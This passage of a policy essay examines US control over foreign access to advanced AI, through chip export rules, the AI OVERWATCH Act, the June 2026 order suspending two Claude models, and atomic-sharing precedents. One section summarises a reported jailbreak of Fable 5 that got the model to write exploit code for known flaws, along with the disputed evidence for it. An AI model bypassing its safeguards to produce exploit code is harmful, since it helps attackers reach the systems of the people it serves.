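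It is unclear how many of these chips reached China. When Washington first approved the H200, Beijing told Chinese companies to pause orders. It later granted conditional approvals while reportedly requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence by December 2026.

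These events complicate the claim that a president can bargain with access better than a board could. A negotiator may get less if its limits can move under pressure than if they are set in law. The president had something to trade, but Khawam argues that banning the H20 and then allowing it again gave Beijing an opening. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, perhaps to hold out for something better, and within months Washington approved the H200.

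### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that export controls barred from buying the best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau first put the text on public display. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

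An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

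The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. None of the five is an adversary of the United States, and all learned in the same week that their own firms would need American permission to buy.

Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals are contestable. In most areas of regulation, a company could challenge such claims in court before complying, but limits on court review make that much harder in export control.

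The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's own security staff. Neither has a role in ordinary licensing. A few days earlier, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) had reported that White House officials were discussing whether Lutnick should lose his job, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia and complaints in Congress about his oversight of exports. That may be why people outside his department wrote its rule.

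Nobody has shown that this reassignment was unlawful, and a defender of elected control can welcome it, because the president was unhappy with one department's work and gave the task to others. But it also shows how little the formal process constrains the president. Congress gave the job to Commerce, which has licensing officers and technical staff, and the White House moved the drafting elsewhere within days.

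### How Congress reviews arms sales

Members of Congress who wanted a say over chip exports could copy the review process for arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive must notify Congress before approving a large arms sale. Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies.

The original law let Congress stop a sale during that period by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. In 1981 Ronald Reagan wanted to sell radar planes to Saudi Arabia, and the House voted against the sale by 301 to 111. The sale went ahead because the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 to 48, a result that three senators could have reversed by changing sides.

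The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but a statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled his. The Court ruled that the House could not do this alone. Its vote was an act of lawmaking because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and the Constitution requires both houses to pass a law and present it to the president to sign or veto. The same reasoning undermined concurrent resolutions, because the president cannot veto them.

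Congress amended the arms law in 1986 to use a joint resolution, which does go to the president. A president who has just proposed a sale will almost certainly veto a resolution against it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. A president can therefore make a disputed sale with the support of 34 senators, whereas before *Chadha* he needed one house on his side.

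That same year, Congress passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed it, and 66 senators voted to override him, one fewer than needed. In 2019 Congress passed three more resolutions, against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but could not override Donald Trump's vetoes. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval since the law began, none of which has blocked a sale.

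Congress still has some influence over these sales. The State Department confidentially tells the relevant committees about a planned sale, usually 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings about the buyer. If the chair or the senior opposition member of one of these committees places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally does not go ahead until it has dealt with the objection. Presidents accept this because it spares them public fights that would embarrass the buyer, and because Congress might otherwise pass a stricter law.

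Holds have no legal force, though. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, and Congress could respond only by passing another resolution that the president could veto. Holds are also hard to reconcile with the principle that voters should know whom to blame. One committee chair, elected by a single state or district, can delay a sale for months in a confidential process. If an ally goes without missiles or gets them on worse terms as a result, most Americans will never know that the chair was responsible.

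### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced chips to China or another named adversary, and would give Congress 30 days to block them.

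The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) requires more than the summary describes. Commerce would have to send two committees a copy of each application, with the number of chips, the final user and every condition of the licence. It would have to certify that there were verifiable ways to stop the chips from helping the adversary's military or intelligence services, that American customers would not face a shortage, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power. It would also have to provide the analysis behind each certification. A separate technical assessment would cover the sale's effect on American leadership in AI and include any alternative view from the Director of National Intelligence.

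The certifications may matter more than the power to block a sale. An official who has to sign a statement that safeguards are verifiable, and attach the evidence, takes a risk that a private case-by-case review does not involve. But the official would still work for the president, so Congress would do better to ask inspectors who gain nothing from the sale whether the safeguards are good enough.

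Besides the veto, Congress's power to block a licence had a practical flaw, because the bill would stop a licence only if the resolution became law within the 30 days. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. To leave time for a veto and two override votes, both houses would have to pass the resolution in well under three weeks, even with the bill's procedures for speeding up debate. Missing the deadline matters more for chips than for arms sales, since chips can ship within days of approval, while a fighter jet takes years to build and Congress can still pass a law before delivery.

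The committee approved a revised version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. It added a second tier, under which Commerce would have to refuse every licence to sell chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell range, to buyers in adversary countries. Commerce would also have to refuse licences for most data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another chip to fit under the limit. The bill gave the president no power to waive these rules.

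The ban avoids the problem of the veto. When Congress reviews sales one at a time, two-thirds of both houses must act quickly to stop each one, whereas a ban blocks sales unless Congress changes the law. Members need to pass the ban only once, and they can attach it to a bill that the president badly wants to sign.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in April with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), kept the ban, the certifications and the 30-day wait, but left out the joint resolution. Congress would have learned about each proposed licence but had no special procedure for blocking it. It could still have tried to pass an ordinary law, but Senate leaders could have delayed that until after the chips had been exported.

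| Version | Ban on the most powerful chips | Notice before other licences | Joint resolution to block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | No | 30 days | Yes |
| House committee, January 2026 | Yes | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Yes |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Yes | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Yes, for 18 months | Commerce certifies to Congress | Not in the sponsor's summary |
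| Defence bill, as reported in December 2026 | Yes, for at least 18 months | 30 days | Reported, but unconfirmed |

All versions of the bill would let Congress review only chip exports to adversaries. The bill would loosen the rules for friendly countries by letting approved American cloud companies install chips there without a licence, as long as they kept control of them. A decision to share AGI would probably begin with allies, and Congress was not trying to review how the president shares chips with them.

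### The White House's objections

Sacks endorsed the constitutional objection to the bill when he shared a social media post calling it an assault on the president's authority and added "Correct." Over two days in January, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill in very similar language, and two of them made the same typing error. Some wrongly warned that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The bill would have let Congress stop a sale that the executive wanted to approve, but would not have let anyone in Congress approve one.

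FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group which supports the bill, replied that it uses the same oversight process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam adds that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, that presidents control exports only because statutes let them, and that no court has struck down the joint-resolution procedure. He also cites a 1998 law in which Congress, worried about technology reaching China, moved commercial satellites from Commerce's control to the State Department's stricter control.

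The sponsors have a much stronger legal argument. *Chadha* limits how Congress may overrule the president but leaves it free to forbid an export by statute. The Supreme Court's remarks on embargoes in *Zivotofsky* also support their position.

The policy objection is stronger. A ban reflects what Congress believed about China and chips when it voted, and may outlast the reasons for it. Khawam would rather the bill had extended notice and review to the most powerful chips, partly because the arms-sales law has survived 50 years of changing threats by setting a procedure instead of an outcome. But he concedes that review works mainly through informal holds, which depend on the executive accepting them, and that the bill's drafters probably could not count on that. He also worries that 30 days is too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated sale from scratch.

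In July, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, presented it as putting President Trump's own restrictions into law. This was partly true, since the administration was not allowing Blackwell sales to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article that the senator reposted, reported that negotiators had cut the ban from two years to 18 months and that the administration had still not taken a public position on the bill.

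Being in the Senate's bill did not guarantee that the measure would become law. A year earlier the Senate had passed a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

This time the scandal at Nvidia helped the sponsors. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that a consensus was developing on limiting China's access to chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to put the Act, and two others on tracking chips and on chipmaking equipment, into the final defence bill.

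Negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December. Faisal reports that it would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The ban matches what Banks announced in July. The power to block licences is not in his April bill or July summary, so either negotiators restored it from the House version or Faisal's report describes a notice period as a power to block. Even with that power, Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop a determined president. The ban would bind him without such a vote, but if it becomes law in December 2026 and lasts only 18 months, it will expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends.

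## The 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two Claude models

Chip licences control who can run powerful AI on their own hardware. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the statute behind those licences for the first time to control who could use AI models over the internet, ordering that foreigners be cut off from two Claude models. The order lasted 18 days. It is probably the closest case so far to a government deciding which foreigners may use AGI, and one cabinet secretary signed it without needing any other department to agree.

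### Anthropic's own choice of partners

Anthropic made the first decisions about foreign access by itself. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos only to companies and agencies it had picked, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic also offered the European Union access, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

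A private company was therefore negotiating with foreign governments over a tool it had warned could help attackers. Anyone who thinks sharing such a model is foreign policy should find this uncomfortable, because no voter in any country could remove the people making the decision.

The Trump administration was not yet claiming the power to make this choice. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary, and the Center for American Progress points out that it explicitly did not authorise any mandatory licence.

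On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

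### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to export either model or to let any foreign person use one, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

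The order did not distinguish between friends and enemies, so it treated a Canadian bank looking for holes in its own software the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The EU lost access that Anthropic had offered it only days before. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on particular models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

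Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes two inconsistencies in the administration's position. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, found it "baffling" that the government would loosen controls on chips for China while denying these models to close allies. A week before the letter, the president had also insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The administration then made Anthropic do something very similar to allied governments, some of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

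### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its own safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported one for Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic reacted.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, which David Sacks gave publicly. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the technique made a cyberweapon usable, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

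Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and said the flaws found were minor and already known. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in tests. It also said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one of them, and that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

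Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its claim is specific and others could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

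The government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first, according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

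Part of the disagreement is about which test to apply. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under an incremental-risk test, a model fails if it lets an adversary do something that the adversary could not already do with other tools. Anthropic assumes this test in its defence, and Fable passes it if Anthropic's results are right. Under a capability test, a model fails if it can do the dangerous thing at all, so it does not matter that Kimi can do it as well.

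Hoefer takes the capability test seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that could count as sensitive. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, which is hard to reconcile with applying the test evenly.

Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. If this was their real concern, most of the public argument about the jailbreak was about the wrong issue.

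Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, and he could have had good reasons for caution. But outsiders cannot rule out spite because they have not seen the evaluation.

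### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

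Fable 5 remained unavailable. This was defensible, because a short list of known organisations is easier to watch than the general public. But the version with fewer safeguards came back first, and no foreign government or company could use either model.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

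These promises support the view that an elected executive can bargain in a way that a board applying fixed criteria cannot. The government lifted a restriction in return for promises that no statute required Anthropic to make. However, it was bargaining with an American company, and the allies that had lost access took no part.

### The "is informed" letter

BIS can send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence. The letter is private, takes effect at once, and can cover goods that need no licence under the published rules. For example, if BIS learns that a Chinese chip factory is about to receive a machine that is not on the control list, it can write to the American supplier that day. It can publish a general rule later if it decides that other suppliers should obey the same limit.

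Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, while the one to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

Such a letter also avoids most of the checks on an ordinary licence application. Kessler told the committee that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not reviewed the order and did not have to. So Energy's engineers, who can appeal to the president over the sale of a few thousand chips, had no formal part in a decision that shut down a model worldwide. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

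The letter cited two legal provisions:

- **15 CFR 744.22** is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **50 USC 4817(b)(1)** is part of the Export Control Reform Act. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

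Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered users in every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for fearing foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear. The statute raises a different difficulty because it also provides for public notice and consultation between departments.

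### Whether using a model is an export

Even if both provisions applied, Commerce still had to show that using a model from abroad is an export. It relied partly on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The rule clearly makes sense for model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology, so an Anthropic employee who gave a foreign colleague a copy would probably be making a deemed export. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, because the model runs on a server that sends back only the answer.

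Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the word's meaning considerably. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not release a technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export as long as they did not receive the underlying technology. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

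One possible government reply is that a foreign company can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, so access eventually lets the company copy much of what the model can do. Anthropic has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay answers by comparing distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of that slow extraction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

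The other reply concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could meet that definition, such as instructions for a cyberattack that uses controlled software. This argument is better because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spelling.

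The critics seem to have the stronger case on remote use, though no court has decided the question. A president can almost certainly use a private letter to stop a company from sending weights abroad, but it is much less clear whether he can stop a foreign ministry from using a model that stays on American servers. This uncertainty matters for sharing AGI because remote access is the easiest kind to end if something goes wrong.

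### What Congress and the courts did

Congress had started to deal with the problem before June. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate a foreigner's use of controlled American technology over a network. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a version in the Senate a month earlier. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, lists no step after that.

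Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power, because Congress would not otherwise need to grant it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt. If the bill passes, it will settle much of the legal argument in favour of the executive. It would also fit the view that elected legislators should set the rules on access, although a law that only grants the power would leave the president to decide which foreigners to cut off.

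On 18 June, six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The members asked about the legal basis, the technical evidence, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The eleventh question was "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored?"

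They wanted answers by 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Kessler's testimony in July addressed the question about other departments but did not give the standard or the evidence.

The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had been using Fable. It sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, one of the few grounds on which anybody can challenge an export control in court. It also argued that a model's output is informational material, which another statute protects from some presidential controls. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

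The executive can withdraw an order before a judge rules on it, so the same dispute could happen again with the law no clearer. A foreign government that loses access would be in a weaker position than Legion, because it would probably rather negotiate with the White House than sue.

### Partner lists after June

On the same day that Mythos returned to the approved American users, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. The administration had requested the limit and did not need to send a letter. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch in July.

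That month the arrangement began to look permanent. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each company's partners for new releases through programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak. A new White House programme called Gold Eagle, meant to help find and fix software flaws, would reportedly handle the approvals.

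A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that companies take part voluntarily, and that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial is partly true. OpenAI published its objections and suffered no known penalty, and the June executive order disclaims mandatory licensing.

But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the path in that order. Every developer had just seen those tools used on Anthropic. A company that then agrees to a request is not really choosing freely, and the government gets most of the benefits of a licence without having to defend one in public.

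It is not clear how officials choose who may use a model. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders were confused about how to become a "trusted partner". In mid-October Conner still could not tell which models the administration's unpublished framework covers or who has a copy.

Restricting foreign access may also achieve less than officials hope. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable. Sacks, who had defended the June order, called this concerning and warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

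### Allies ask to join

At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, while the order was still in force, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most capable models. Chatham House warned that the scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Choosing the countries would openly be a matter of diplomacy, as supporters of elected control think it should be. The available accounts do not describe an agreement or any criteria for joining.

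Foreign partners did not regain their previous position when the order was lifted. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos to international partners. The EU had an offer from the company at the start of June but was discussing access again at the end of the month. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

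Britain had the closest working relationship with the developers but fared little better. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Politico revealed the White House's request to the developers two weeks later.

According to Stan, the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, not from Commerce or the State Department. To explain it, a senior official said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was not published anywhere the British could have read it. The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That is understandable, but the institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the spring, so keeping the institute out also deprived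 the United States of a capable second opinion.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. It gave no reason for the change, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. The public learned of both the restriction and its removal from newspapers.

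### Speed, responsibility and reversals

The best defence of the June order is that the executive acted within three days of the models' release. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, every extra day might have let attackers obtain working code that no later order could take back. A board that had to notify Anthropic, collect evidence and hear both sides would probably have taken weeks. When a Republican asked whether BIS should be writing rules instead, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

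Lutnick also signed the letters that imposed and loosened the controls, so members of Congress knew where to send their questions. Voters who disliked the result could blame the president who appointed him. Hamilton wanted roughly this kind of accountability from a single executive.

The later episodes are much less like that. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence who approves a partner list, and an unnamed official made the request about the British institute public. A private request is unsigned, and the company is left to announce the result as its own decision. Elected leaders therefore still hold the power but bear much less of the responsibility that was supposed to justify it.

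Urgency can explain why Anthropic had no hearing on 12 June, but not why Commerce published no standard or evidence in the next 18 days, or why the framework was still secret in October. Rozenshtein, who thought the order was at least legally plausible, concluded that if the government wanted to switch models on and off, Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic had asked for something similar, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair statutory process.

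Publishing a standard would not by itself make the decision democratic. China drafted its own export controls on AI technologies in October 2026, but even if its officials publish clear criteria and follow them, Chinese voters cannot remove the government that decides. American voters could remove their leaders when Washington acted in June, but the rule it applied was not public.

The reversals are harder to judge. The government dropped the order after 18 days, while most regulators would have taken longer to correct a bad order, and an independent board might have defended its first decision for months. But the government did not say which facts had changed, so allies cannot tell what would cause another cut-off or how to avoid it.

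One dispute in June was over whether other models could already do what Fable had done, a question that did not depend on anybody's foreign policy. CAISI had the staff to test this, but it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the order, and he alone decided whether its findings would change anything.

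## Sharing atomic secrets, 1943 to 1958

When the United States cut its allies off from Claude in June 2026, none of them had an American promise of access. Britain had such a promise for atomic energy in the 1940s, signed by a president, but lost most of what it expected within a year of the war's end. Congress then banned sharing, and the United States also proposed an international authority.

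### The promises of Roosevelt and Churchill

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the project.

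The terms on sharing favoured the Americans, who were paying for most of the factories. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange ideas freely, but the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing the design of large plants. Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial benefits after the war beyond what the president considered fair.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short memorandum. They agreed that full collaboration between their governments for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. They also rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the atomic project and seek international control.

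American voters did not know about these promises when they re-elected Roosevelt that November, nor did British voters when they voted Churchill out the next July. Most officials did not know about them either. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the Americans responsible for the project had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park memorandum. According to an editor's note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a copy. The Air Ministry photographed theirs and flew it out to him.

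The arrangement worked while the war lasted, and in July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, thought this entitled Britain to American help in building a plutonium reactor. Truman replied in the spring of 1946 that he had meant only basic science and would not have signed otherwise. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, summarised the quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. He records another American objection, that the United Nations Charter might require a new agreement to be registered and therefore made public.

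Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It forbade most sharing with any country, and the senators who wrote it had not seen the Quebec Agreement.

Churchill made the agreement public in April 1954, in a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard. He said that two years earlier he had shown it to Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, who told him that "there would have been no MacMahon Act" if senators had seen it. Attlee answered that the Truman administration had been willing to cooperate until Congress stopped it. He said he could hardly have guessed that a president would not tell his own party's senators about an agreement their bill would override.

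McMahon had died by then, but he had said publicly that nobody disclosed the agreements to his committee. Disclosure might not have saved them, however. Truman had refused to help with the reactor months before the Act became law, so Attlee's account is too kind to the administration. When other senators learned of the agreement, they wanted to end it. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a meeting in November 1947 with Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, two senior Republicans. Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the administration did not achieve its aims, which included ending Britain's veto over the bomb.

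The British gave way in January 1948 and accepted an arrangement called a modus vivendi, which ended their right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. It also gave the Americans all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and much of Britain's own stockpile. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that even these exchanges seemed "heavily loaded in our favor", because the Americans stood to learn more than they gave.

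Both governments later treated the Quebec Agreement as an international agreement. Britain's treaty records list it as in force from the day of signature, and the State Department eventually published it in its official treaty series. But only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved after the 1946 Act could override the Act, so a president's earlier promise could not.

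The promise still had some value, since American officials thought they had to negotiate an end to the veto clause rather than ignore it. But it failed when Britain most needed it, after Roosevelt had died and his successor wanted something different. In 1943 the promise formally satisfied Premise 2, that voters must be able to remove the people who control foreign policy. But voters had never heard of it, and an ally could not rely on a promise that the next president and Congress had never accepted. In Parliament in 1954, the Labour MP Sydney Silverman asked for all the atomic agreements since 1943, arguing that people were entitled to know what governments had done in their name.

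### The ban in the 1946 Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. It created a category of "restricted data" covering weapons, the production of bomb material and atomic power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

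The Act also set up the Atomic Energy Commission, which comes close to an independent body in the sense used here. Its five members served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned nearly all the plants that could make material for a bomb. Congress let it run them and decide which data were safe to publish, but gave it no power to choose foreign recipients. It could not supply bomb material to any foreign government, even a close ally.

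The ban was less absolute in practice than on paper. The executive reasoned that the Act allowed exchanges that served American security, and used this interpretation to justify the nine areas in the modus vivendi. Members of the Joint Committee checked, mostly in secret, that the executive kept to this interpretation.

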